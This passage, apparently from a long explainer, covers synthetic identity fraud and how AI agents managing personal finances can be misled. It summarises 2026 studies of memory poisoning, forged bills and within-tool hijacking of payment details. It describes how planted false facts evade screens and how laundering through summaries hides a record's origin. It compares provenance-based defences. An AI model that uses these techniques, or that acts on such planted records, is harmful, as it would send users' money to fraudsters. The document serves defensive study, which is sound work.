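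The auditors chose the 30 reports deliberately, so the result doesn't give an error rate. The audit also didn't cover the service that lenders use. Agency officials had told the GAO that they used the same matching logic across more than 3,500 data exchanges, but the auditors found that the rules differed between systems, so it is unclear how many of these faults affect lenders.

A "yes" shows that the three details belong together, but not that the applicant is the person they describe, so someone who has stolen Ana's name, birth date and number would pass. In 2020, experts told the Federal Reserve that the service might push fraudsters from synthetic identities towards ordinary identity theft. In SentiLink's later figures, identity theft rose while synthetic fraud fell, which fits this prediction but doesn't show that the service was the cause.

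### Why most flags can be wrong

Synthetic identities are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as they can with false records. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applicants, of whom 500 are synthetic. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Genuine | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
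| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,445 flags are correct, or 31%. In general, if p is the share of applicants who are synthetic, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The flag still raises the chance that an applicant's identity is synthetic from 0.5% to 31%. That would justify another check but not an automatic refusal, since more than two-thirds of the people refused would be genuine.

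Improving the detection rate would barely increase the share of flags that are correct, which would be 33% even if the detector caught all 500 synthetic applicants. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to 82%. With the original detector, the share would be 71% at an institution where 2.7% of applicants were synthetic, the highest rate that SentiLink suggested for approved accounts.

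Companies often advertise detectors with summary statistics that hide this problem. SentiLink reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.94 for its score, which means that at the best threshold, the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by 94 percentage points. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would have that gap, as would one with rates of 99% and 5%. Among the 100,000 applicants, 32% of the first detector's flags would be correct, compared with only 9% of the second's.

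More usefully, SentiLink also publishes the approximate share of applications that are fraudulent at each score. Many lenders flag applications that score 700 or more. About 41% of those scoring between 700 and 749 are fraudulent, as are practically all of those above 900. The shares vary between lenders, and SentiLink's own analysts decide which applications count as fraudulent.

A second check can remove many of the false flags. SentiLink recommends sending only high-scoring applications to the Social Security Administration. Its early figures imply that the agency's check wrongly fails about 4% of genuine people. Suppose it also fails every synthetic applicant:

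- If the lender checks all 100,000 applicants, 500 synthetic and 3,980 genuine applicants fail, so 11% of the failures are correct.
- If it checks only the 1,445 flagged applicants, 450 synthetic and about 40 genuine applicants fail, so 92% of the failures are correct.

The second result assumes that flagged genuine people are no more likely than others to fail the agency's check. That may be too optimistic, because a recent name change could cause a genuine person both to be flagged and to fail the check. If 20% of flagged genuine people failed, the share of failures that are correct would drop to 69%.

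An agent that checked every payee and business contact for signs of a fabricated identity would need either a very low false positive rate or a second source whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check.

### Frauds that lenders record as bad debts

A detector learns from past cases labelled as fraudulent or genuine. When a thief impersonates Ana, she can supply the label by reporting the account. Mitek's *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud* explains that synthetic identities rarely produce such a report, because the lender is usually the only victim. When a synthetic customer such as Sam stops paying, he looks like a customer who ran out of money. The lender may decide that investigating would cost too much and record the loss as ordinary bad debt.

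This gives the detector wrong labels. Suppose the lender recognises only 100 of the 500 synthetic applicants in the earlier example. A new model trained on its records would learn from the other 400 as if they were real customers. The 100 correctly labelled cases probably wouldn't be typical either. If most were careless frauds, the model would mainly learn to catch that kind.

Wrong labels also make a good detector look bad. If it flagged 450 synthetic applicants, including 90 of the 100 that the lender had recognised, the lender would count the other 360 correct flags as false alarms. The lender would calculate that 6% of all its flags were correct, when the true share was 31%, and might stop using the detector.

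Lenders can't tell which identities are synthetic just by waiting to see who repays. TransUnion found that lenders had written off less than 30% of the accounts of likely synthetic identities. The Federal Reserve infers that the other 70% or so were temporarily behaving like normal customers, but some may have been real customers whom TransUnion wrongly suspected.

SentiLink has its own analysts classify applications rather than relying on lenders' labels. When testing its model, it uses only information that existed when the person applied. It also keeps similar applications together, in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model could score well by recognising an identity from its training data. These precautions make the test more realistic, but if the analysts mistake an invented person for a real one, the test counts the same mistake by the model as correct.

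Companies that develop agents could face a similar problem. If Ana's agent pays a false debt and she never notices, the company will record a successful payment. A developer who learned only from users' complaints would train the agent on that payment as an example of good work. This is an inference, but the credit industry's experience suggests that developers need to investigate some apparently normal cases too.

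### What one person's agent can see

Most of the strongest signals come from comparing many people, while a personal agent usually sees the data of one. Ana's agent would have roughly this view:

| Signal | Can Ana's agent see it? |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names, addresses or accounts in her own report | Yes, if she connects the full report |
| A history that is too short for the person's age | Yes for Ana, and for others only if they share their records |
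| Her Social Security number on somebody else's application | Only if a bureau attaches the application or the account to her file |
| An address, phone or device that many applicants share | No, this needs data from many people |
| Links between accounts at several lenders | Only among Ana's own accounts |
| A mismatch in the Social Security Administration's records | No, the service is for financial institutions and companies acting for them, and needs the person's written consent |

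Even if Ana could use the Social Security service, it would only confirm that her name, birth date and number match. It wouldn't show whether Sam had also used the number. A clean credit report wouldn't rule that out either, because the bureau may keep Sam's debts in a separate file.

Ana's agent would be more likely to encounter an invented person if she had to decide whether to trust someone else's records. Suppose she rents out a spare room and Sam applies with a credit report showing three years of on-time payments. Her agent could notice that the history is short for his age, but it couldn't see whether 30 other people had given lenders the same phone number, so finding no sign of fraud would be weak evidence that Sam is real.

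A company that ran agents for millions of people could search for links among its users, but it would have to compare highly sensitive data for a purpose many users may not expect. It would also miss everyone who used another company's agent. A shared service that answered narrow questions could expose less. Experts suggested to the Federal Reserve that banks could use a similar service, a central database that could confirm a customer was old enough for a product without revealing their birth date. An agent could ask such a service whether a phone number appeared on an unusual number of applications, without learning whose applications they were.

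## Can an agent judge a record by its content or its source?

Ana's agent can't compare her with millions of other borrowers, so when a $1,840 debt turns up, it has to rely mainly on the record's text and source. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the text of a plausible false record gives very little sign that it is false. Knowing the source can limit the damage from a planted record, but it doesn't show whether the record is true.

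### Plain false statements in an agent's memory

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much harm false statements do in an agent's memory when they contain no instructions. The experiment used Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's company, and LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model received the true answer, invented a plausible false one and wrote three short conversations that repeated the false answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted conversations gave the number as 15.

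These 360 conversations made up only 1.2% of the stored memories, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis passes the 15 best-matching memories to the model that writes the answer. On average, 20% of those memories were false, which means that the 15 included all three planted conversations for almost every question. One of the planted conversations always ranked first.

The attacker knew the questions and could reuse their wording. This is less of an advantage in personal finance than it seems, because anyone could guess that Ana will ask what she owes. The attacker wrote each conversation once and never tested which wording worked best, so a more persistent attacker could probably do more damage.

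Aegis screens every memory before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, searches for typical prompt injection phrases, and has a language model check suspicious or untrusted text. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as that model, the screen detected 83.2% of one set of prompt injections but refused none of the 360 false conversations.

The screen wasn't unusually weak. It wrongly flagged only 3.5% of harmless text full of suspicious words. Karunanidhi's summary gives the rate as 1.5%, but the detailed results show that this figure covers only the first three checks. About three-quarters of the screen's detections in that set came from the check for secrets, because the injections contained text that looked like passwords or keys, which a record of a false debt doesn't need to contain.

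### Why the text doesn't show that a record is false

"You have 15 playlists" and "You have 20 playlists" have the same form and tone. To reject the false one, a screen would need access to the actual number of playlists, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi therefore argues that a better screen would also fail, because it would still lack this information.

Some false records can be detected from their content, for instance because they contain impossible dates. A screen that also read the existing memories could detect that 15 contradicts 20. But it couldn't determine which number was right, because people's circumstances change and the newer memory is often correct. An invented debt may not contradict anything, as in Ana's case, where no record states that she doesn't owe this collector $1,840.

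In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found a similar limit with planted emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five memory designs and four models, agents stored about 98% of the planted messages, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did.

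Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to check the messages for prompt injection. It flagged 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. DataFilter, a model trained to find prompt injections, flagged none of either kind. The ChatGPT model seems to have reacted mainly to a commanding tone, which the sender of a false bill can easily avoid.

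One research team's defence scores each new memory on seven points, including how far to trust the sender, whether the memory contradicts others and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. It screens memories again when the agent retrieves them. The strictest version reduced the attack success rate to below 12% for three of the four models tested. The rate was 20% for the fourth, a small Llama model. Information about the sender may have helped, but the checklist also covers content, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The attackers didn't know about the defence or try to get around it.

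### Ranking memories by source

Aegis's second defence labels each memory by the channel through which it arrived. It marks what the user types as "internal", and web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents as "untrusted". Software can assign these labels without checking whether a memory is true, so an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one may be wrong.

When the agent looks something up, Aegis uses the label to rank the results. Leaving out some smaller terms, such as the memory's age, the score is:

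score = w<sub>s</sub> × similarity + w<sub>t</sub> × source value

Similarity measures how closely the memory's meaning matches the question. The source value is 0.7 for an internal memory and 0 for an untrusted one. Aegis came with weights of w<sub>s</sub> = 0.60 on similarity and w<sub>t</sub> = 0.15 on source, so an internal memory got a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. That could offset a similarity gap of 0.105/0.60 = 0.175, but the false conversations, which copied the wording of the questions, had gained 0.32 in similarity over the genuine evidence. Accuracy was 31.7% with this defence, statistically indistinguishable from the 30.0% without it.

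Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w<sub>s</sub> = 0.45 and w<sub>t</sub> = 0.35, which raised the gap that the source could offset to 0.544. The similarities in this example are assumptions, but the weights are the real ones:

| Memory | Similarity | Score, original weights | Score, stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Untrusted and false | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
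| Untrusted and true, a perfect match | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

The stronger weights push the false memory below the internal one, as intended. They do the same to the true memory, even though it matches the question perfectly and the internal memory matches only half as well. Karunanidhi tested the effect on three sets of memories:

| Set of memories | Accuracy, source ignored | Accuracy, stronger weights |
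|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories are untrusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Many harmless memories are untrusted too, but none contains the answer | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answer is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% is inflated because nearly a fifth of the memories in that set were both untrusted and irrelevant, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. In the last set, no memory containing the answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The agent nearly always said that it didn't know, which is better than a false answer but could still hurt Ana. Her agent might never mention a real debt if the only notice of it were an email she had forwarded.

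Karunanidhi concludes that no choice of weights would work well, because any weight that stops a skilled attacker also excludes useful untrusted memories. However, the experiment tested only two settings, so an intermediate one might do better with other data. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted, but hasn't built or tested this. The limit would have to be tight, because three false memories out of 15 were enough to cause the original collapse, and a 20% cap would have allowed all three.

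### How a record loses its origin

A source label is useful only if it stays with the record. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which an untrusted record can come to look trustworthy. A forged collection letter in Ana's email could go through all of them:

- **Summary.** Her agent reads the letter and saves the note "Ana owes a collector $1,840". The note now looks like the agent's own conclusion.
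- **Trusted tool.** The agent enters the debt in her budgeting app. A month later the app returns it, and the debt seems to come from the app.
- **Manufactured agreement.** The fraudster sends two more letters and puts up a web page with the same details, so that four sources appear to agree.

An agent can't recover a record's source from a summary that left it out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes this point about agent memory in general. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering memories by source failed when the filter ran after an unsafe summary. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), the security organisation OWASP already recommends attaching provenance every time an agent writes to memory.

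Louck's defence, origin-bound authority, labels the record with its origin at that moment and uses the label to decide which actions the record can lead to. Separate software, not the language model, assigns the label based on the channel the record came through. Only a record from the user or a trusted tool can lead to a consequential action such as a payment. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted record is also untrusted, including its summaries and the output of any tool that receives the record. The debt would therefore keep its original label when Ana's budgeting app returned it.

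An agent can still act on an untrusted record if at least two independent trusted sources support the relevant value, or if the user approves that specific action. Untrusted messages don't count as support, even if many of them repeat the value.

A message's claim that it has been verified does not prove that it is genuine. Louck tested planted records containing phrases such as "Bank-confirmed", and a language model that judged records by their content let 12.9% of those attacks through. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when the claim is unauthenticated. The software that fetches a record should therefore label it with its source, because anyone can type "from Experian" in an email.

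### What the machine-checked result proves

Louck described the system as a small formal model and used a program to check every situation it could reach. With three stored memories, up to two sessions and a requirement of two supporting sources, the model could reach 3,270 situations. No untrusted record caused a consequential action in any of them without the required support or approval. The program also found ways around rules that rely on a record's content or on a history of how the agent derived it, because summarizing a record can change its content and break that history. When Louck stopped the system from recording where records came from, the protection failed.

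The result is partly true by construction, because the rule that permits an action is the same as the safety condition that the program checks. The proof is still useful because it shows that no sequence of summaries and copies within the model bypasses the rule. Louck extends the proof to any number of memories and sessions with a further machine check of single steps and an argument by hand.

The proof assumes that the software labels every channel correctly, the attacker can't fake the user's approval, and the supporting sources are independent. It doesn't cover whether a record is true. The safety condition restricts only untrusted records, so a payment triggered by a trusted source's false record of a debt wouldn't violate it.

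In tests with eight models, Louck compared origin-bound authority with simplified versions of other defences. The table gives the attack success rate, in this case the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action:

| How the defence decides | Direct attack | Attack with disguised origin |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Judges the content | 0% | 68% |
| Traces how the agent derived the record | 0% | 47% |
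| Controls data within a session but assumes that memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Binds authority to origin | 0% | 0% |

Origin-bound authority also allowed every legitimate action supported by two trusted sources, but required the user's confirmation for all other legitimate actions. Louck didn't measure how often two such sources exist in everyday use, so it's unknown how often users would be interrupted.

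A stricter content check couldn't match this. Louck had a model score each record for maliciousness and tried different cut-offs. A cut-off strict enough to block every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and one that allowed all the legitimate actions let through 25.9% of the attacks.

Louck's defence protects an agent's actions but not its advice. Ana's agent couldn't pay the forged bill without her approval, but it could still tell her that she owes $1,840, and she might then approve the payment.

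### When is a second source independent?

Two sources with different names can still share a mistake. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, 60 questions about company filings, each with a passage containing the answer. The model answered every question five times. The researchers then changed the key figure in each passage by 18% to 27% and repeated the test.

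The five answers agreed 55% of the time with correct passages and 59% with altered ones. The majority was right for 50% of questions with correct passages, but for none with altered ones. An agent that took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been slightly more confident in the false figures.

Rajpurohit and colleagues also compared two ways to check the answers. The first searched for the answer's figure in the passage the model had read, and caught 35% of the errors. The second searched for it in the original, unaltered passage, and caught 77%, including every error the first had found. The second check probably missed the remaining 23% because it tested only whether the figure appeared somewhere in the original, and the model sometimes gave a real figure that answered a different question. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, showed the same pattern on 40 questions,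 where the two checks caught 68% and 90% of the errors.

These rates are upper limits because the researchers had a perfect original to check against, but Ana's agent has no such copy of the collector's ledger. In a live test of the same system, someone asked for the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue and received sample figures for its rival AMD. The automatic check approved the answer because every number matched the system's notes, but it didn't check whether the notes were about the right company.

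Ana's $1,840 debt appears in the reports of all three credit bureaus. If one collector reported it to all three, the reports count as a single source on whether she owes the money. Suppose her agent starts with even odds that the debt is real, and that a source is four times as likely to list a real debt as a false one. Three independent sources would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%, while three copies of one report would raise them only to 4 to 1, or 80%.

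Between these extremes, sources can be partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for estimates with normally distributed errors. If k sources are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent sources:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three sources count as three independent sources if ρ is 0, as one and a half if ρ is 0.5, and as one if ρ is 1. A filing error by a bureau is a less likely explanation for a debt when all three bureaus list it than when only one does. But the bureaus match records using similar details from the same collector, so all three could make the same mistake.

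Language models don't reliably apply this reasoning, even when they can identify shared sources. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat two papers about the same medical trial as independent evidence. For three medical claims, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which paper came from a separate trial in all ten attempts per claim. When asked to weigh the evidence instead, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent in all five attempts per claim. On two later claims, labelling each paper with its trial and telling the model to combine the papers by trial reduced this error from four in five attempts to none. Results for other models were mixed.

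By analogy, an agent's software could group Ana's credit records by the company that reported them before the model reads them. A general instruction to count each source once is less reliable. Shao and colleagues tested one on artificial problems in which two sources each supplied three reports. The instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5's answers closer to the correct probability when the reports from a source were exact copies, but made them worse when the reports shared a source label and had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly when the errors were independent, and their answers also got worse because they discarded useful evidence.

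Attackers can exploit agents' tendency to trust claims that several sources agree on. In March 2026, the makers of a televised investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, using ten agents that search the web before recommending products. They planted the same number of pages about invented brands in each of three styles: bare claims, claims within realistic guides or reviews, and claims with apparent support such as certificates, ratings and test reports.

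Even with a prompt that warned them about planted content, agents that came across an invented brand recommended it in 28.6% of cases when the claims about it had no support and 38.6% when they had apparent support. The agents found independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of cases under both conditions, so less checking doesn't explain the difference. Among agents that first accepted the brand and then checked it, nine of 11 reversed that judgment when the claims had no support, compared with two of three when they had apparent support. That is too few cases to show that apparent support makes agents less likely to correct themselves. The rise in recommendations is better evidence that false support works, although the pages with support also looked more official in other ways.

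Louck requires independent sources to have separate identities, separate management and no shared supplier of data. The last condition is the hardest to check. In one test, the attacker controlled two trusted sources that depended on the same system. Counting them as two independent sources let 67% of attacks succeed, while a check that accounted for the shared system stopped all of them. But such a check needs information about how sources are connected. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are separate companies, so software that compared only company names would count them as three independent sources even if they got data from the same supplier.

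None of the obvious second sources for Ana's debt is perfect:

| Second source | What it can add | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Another bureau | Whether only one bureau lists the debt | An error in the collector's report |
| The collector | Whether the bureau copied the record correctly | An error in the collector's ledger |
| The original creditor | Whether the debt existed and who incurred it | A later payment to the collector, or an error in its own books |
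| Ana's bank records | Whether she paid from a connected account | A payment from another account, or a debt she never paid |
| Ana | Whether she used the service or recognises the bill | A bill she forgot or never received |

The original creditor is often the most useful source, because its records predate the collector's. The agent should look up the creditor's contact details itself, since a forged letter could include a phone number that reaches the fraudster.

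### False records from trusted sources

The main objection to judging records by source is that a trusted channel can deliver a false record. For example, a genuine Experian report sent over a secure connection can still contain an error from a debt collector's ledger. Fraudsters can also put false records into credit files, as the sham companies in the 2013 synthetic identity case did.

The objection is especially serious for origin-bound authority. Louck's rule checks for two supporting sources only if an untrusted record influenced the action. If a developer classed Experian as a trusted tool, the agent could pay a false debt from its report without any second source. It would test the forged letter in Ana's inbox more strictly than the collector's mistake, even though the mistake might be harder for her to recognise.

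A developer could reduce this problem by specifying more precisely which facts the agent should trust each source for. Experian is an excellent source on what its own files contain, but it has only the collector's word that Ana owes the money. An agent could therefore accept the report as proof that a lender may see the debt, but not as enough reason to pay it. Neither Louck nor Karunanidhi tested such a policy.

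So the objection defeats the idea that a trusted source makes a record true, but source labels still have a use. If untrusted emails can't trigger payments, a fraudster has to get a false debt into a bureau's files, take over a trusted service or persuade Ana to approve the payment. Each of these is usually harder than sending an email. With good provenance, Ana's agent could answer some questions about the debt but not others:

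| Question | Can provenance answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the record come from Experian? | Yes, if the connection verifies Experian's identity |
| Who reported it to Experian? | Yes, if the report names the company |
| Do the three bureaus' records have the same origin? | Often, by comparing the company and the account details |
| How old is the information? | Yes, if the record has a reporting date |
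| Does the debt belong to Ana or to another woman? | No |
| Did the collector record the amount and the payments correctly? | No |

Even when a record's source doesn't establish whether Ana owes the $1,840, it can indicate who might have made a mistake. If all three credit reports name the same collector, her agent should question the collector's records. If only Experian lists the debt, Experian may have matched it to the wrong person. If no bureau lists it and the agent's only source is an email, the email may be a forgery, or the debt may be real but not yet reported by the collector.

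## What can an agent do before it acts on a doubtful record?

When Ana's agent can't tell whether a record is true, it still has to choose whether to pay, wait, ask or investigate. Payments are the hardest case because the agent can make exactly the payment Ana requested and still send the money to the wrong account.

### The right payment with a false detail

Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay her plumber $240. Her bank has the plumber saved as a payee, with an account number ending in 4471. An email that seems to come from the plumber gives a new account number ending in 9026. If the agent uses the new number, it will pay a fraudster, even though it did what Ana asked with the tool she expected.

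An attacker can change the amount in the same way. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted "correction" gives a false total, so the colleague receives the wrong amount. A defence that looks only for unexpected actions misses both attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep the permitted tool but change a sensitive detail.

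In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work. Their benchmark, FactAuthBench, builds on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. FactAuthBench has 144 cases from banking, travel, office work and the messaging app Slack. Each case pairs a clean run with one in which the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as an email, a review or a note on a transaction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out a tool call containing the attacker's value.

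Without a defence, 93.06% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% against the older GPT-4o. Several existing defences helped only a little. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, still let 69.44% of attacks on Qwen succeed. MELON, which reruns the task to see whether outside content prompted an action, let 79.17% succeed. Both mainly protect against new instructions or actions, which these attacks don't need.

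Some stronger models are vulnerable too. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on preparing payments from several documents, one of which contained a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every attack. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the injection whenever they read the altered document on its own. When they read all the documents together, they proposed a fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. Because these attacks included instructions, Opus's result doesn't show how it would handle a false account number with no instructions attached.

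### Checking where each detail came from

Wang, Ma and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, checks the source of each important detail before the agent makes a payment. For the plumber, it would work like this:

1. AuthorityFlow divides what the agent has read into parts that each have one origin. It then uses Ana's request to decide which part may supply which detail. Her request supplies the amount, and only the bank's payee record may supply the account. AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it looks at the proposed payment, so a persuasive email can't change them.
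2. The agent proposes to send $240 to the account ending in 9026. AuthorityFlow traces that number to the email, along with any facts the agent relied on to reach it, such as the claim that the plumber has changed banks.
3. AuthorityFlow checks whether the email supports the value and whether it may supply that detail. The email does contain 9026, but it may not supply the account, so AuthorityFlow blocks the payment. A payment to 4471 would pass both checks.

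With AuthorityFlow, the attack success rate on Qwen fell from 93.06% to 9.03%. The agent completed 82.64% of the clean tasks, compared with 90.28% without a defence.

Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Attacks succeeded 62.50% of the time without the check on whether a source may supply a detail, and 28.47% of the time without the check on whether the source supports the value. Giving each source a fixed level of trust for all tasks barely affected security but reduced the completion rate to 59.72%. An email that shouldn't supply an account number can still be a good source for the time of a meeting, so a fixed level of trust blocks too much. Ranking memories by source had the same weakness.

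AuthorityFlow relies on a language model to interpret the request and trace the values, and it is less effective with a worse model. When Llama-3.3-70B did this work, the attack success rate rose to 24.31% and the completion rate fell to 62.50%. The experiments didn't test attackers who adapted their methods to get around AuthorityFlow.

### How much usefulness to give up for security

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, is stricter. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside content and extracts values from it. Software tags each value with its source and checks the tags against a set of policies whenever the program calls a tool. A malicious email therefore can't add a step to the program, but the policies still have to stop any value it changes, such as an account number,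 from reaching the payment.

These are the results on Qwen:

| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 3.47% | 93.06% |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.75% | 29.17% | 0.69% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 84.72% | 58.33% | 9.03% |

CaMeL let through one of 144 attacks, compared with 13 for AuthorityFlow, but it completed about half as many clean tasks. Results on GPT-4o were similar.

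The better choice depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks and attackers target 100 of them. At these rates, CaMeL would stop about eight more attacks than AuthorityFlow but leave about 39,000 more ordinary tasks unfinished, so it would be the better choice only if a successful attack did more than 4,000 times as much harm as an unfinished task. If attackers targeted 10,000 of the tasks, CaMeL would stop about 830 more attacks and leave about 35,000 more ordinary tasks unfinished, so it would be the better choice only if a successful attack did more than about 40 times as much harm.

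Blocking the payment to 9026 protects Ana's money, but the plumber still doesn't get paid. The repair step in the last row addresses this by proposing a new value, here 4471, and putting it through the same checks. Repair more than doubled the share of tasks completed under attack without letting more attacks succeed.

Repair can't help if the right value appears only in an untrusted source. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated user who asks an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill. Their defence, ROPE, accepts such a number only from the user's request, an authenticated source that the user named or, for some actions, the user's own protected records. ROPE refused the payment, so the genuine bill stayed unpaid.

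ROPE most often blocked legitimate work when a legitimate value came only from content an attacker could have written. In tests without attacks, 96 of the failed tasks included a refusal by ROPE, and 83 of those involved such a value. ROPE still preserved far more usefulness than CaMeL, which completed no tasks on AgentDyn, the harder of the study's two benchmarks.

Pandey and colleagues prove that if an attacker could have altered the only source of a value, no rule can safely accept that value without outside information, because a genuine electricity bill and an altered one could look identical. They therefore require the account to match the payee's name at the bank and appear on a list of approved payees, but the amount only has to stay within what the buyer authorised. Ana's agent could similarly compare the account number on the bill with the one she paid last month, and ask her about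 any change.

### When the protected record is false

These defences assume at least one record is trustworthy. AuthorityFlow's design assumes the attacker can't alter protected records, and ROPE's security proof requires protected records to contain only values from trusted origins. Neither system checks whether a protected record is true.

Suppose a fraudster phoned Ana last year and persuaded her to save 9026 as the plumber's account. No experiment has tested this situation, but AuthorityFlow's design implies these results:

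| Saved payee record | Account in the email | Account the agent proposes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 (correct) | 9026 (false) | 9026 | AuthorityFlow blocks the payment, and repair restores 4471 |
| 9026 (false) | None | 9026 | The fraudster gets the money |
| 9026 (false) | 4471 (correct) | 4471 | AuthorityFlow blocks the correct payment, and repair may replace 4471 with 9026 |

In the last row, the defence could turn a correct payment into a fraudulent one.

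Ana's agent could pay the $1,840 debt in the same way, as it could with origin-bound authority. If Ana asks it to pay off the debts in her credit report, the report becomes the permitted source, and AuthorityFlow would allow the payment even if the collector's ledger is wrong. The attack success rate of 9.03% therefore applies only when a true protected record conflicts with false outside content.

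An agent can also damage a protected record, for example by copying 9026 from the email into Ana's payee list. Ma and colleagues prevent this by allowing the agent to write a value into a protected record only after a check at least as strict as the one required to use that value later. This keeps out new false values from untrusted sources but doesn't remove those already in the record.

False content can also affect an agent's judgement without changing any payment details. Qu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) that CaMeL controls which tools an agent uses and what data it passes to them, but not how the agent weighs what it reads. CaMeL therefore doesn't protect the agent's advice from false content, and neither does origin-bound authority.

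### When is a check worth its cost?

If the agent doubts a record that it would normally trust, it needs new evidence, and getting evidence takes time or money. A simple rule can help it decide whether to bother. Let:

- q be the chance that the record is false
- d be the chance that the check reveals this if it is
- L be the loss that Ana would avoid by finding out in time
- c be the cost of the check.

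If the agent pays without checking, the expected loss is q × L. If it checks first, Ana bears the cost c, and the check still misses some false records, so the expected loss is c + q × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore the better choice when:

q × d × L > c

In the FTC's study, about 8% of debts in collection needed a change. If Ana's debt has a slightly higher chance of being false, 10%, and contacting the original creditor would reveal a false debt 70% of the time, the expected benefit of checking is 0.1 × 0.7 × $1,840, or about $129. If the check costs $20, mostly in Ana's time, the agent should do it. For a $12 charge with the same probabilities, the expected benefit is only $0.84, so the agent should not spend $20 on a check.

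The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly flags a share f of genuine records, and each mistake costs Ana F, perhaps as a late fee, the agent should add (1 − q) × f × F to the cost. With a false positive rate of 5% and a $100 fee, this adds $4.50. That doesn't change the decision about the $1,840 debt, but it could for a smaller one.

L can also be smaller or larger than the payment. If Ana could expect to recover 90% of the $1,840 after a mistake, L would be $184 and the benefit of checking would be about $13, less than the check costs. If a false debt might also lead her to postpone buying a house, L could be much more than $1,840.

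A check is useful only if it could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a delivery address from 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably send ordinary printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide when to check from a reliability score alone.

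Their system, AMV-Guard, uses a more elaborate version of this reasoning to decide whether an agent should act, check or decline. When only the size of the possible loss varied, AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In a simulation with stale and contradictory memories, an agent that always acted did harm in 66.67% of cases, and one that checked everything did harm in 23.67%. The second agent probably still did harm because some facts had no available check and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard did no harm, and its checking cost was 38% lower than that of the agent that checked everything.

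But AMV-Guard often prevented harm by stopping the agent from acting. It let the agent act in only 44.17% of cases, compared with 62.67% for the agent that checked everything. In a second simulated environment, where the researchers used only part of the system, 7.89% of cases still ended in harm. Harm includes only the kinds of loss that the simulations measured.

### If the agent doesn't know the chance of an error

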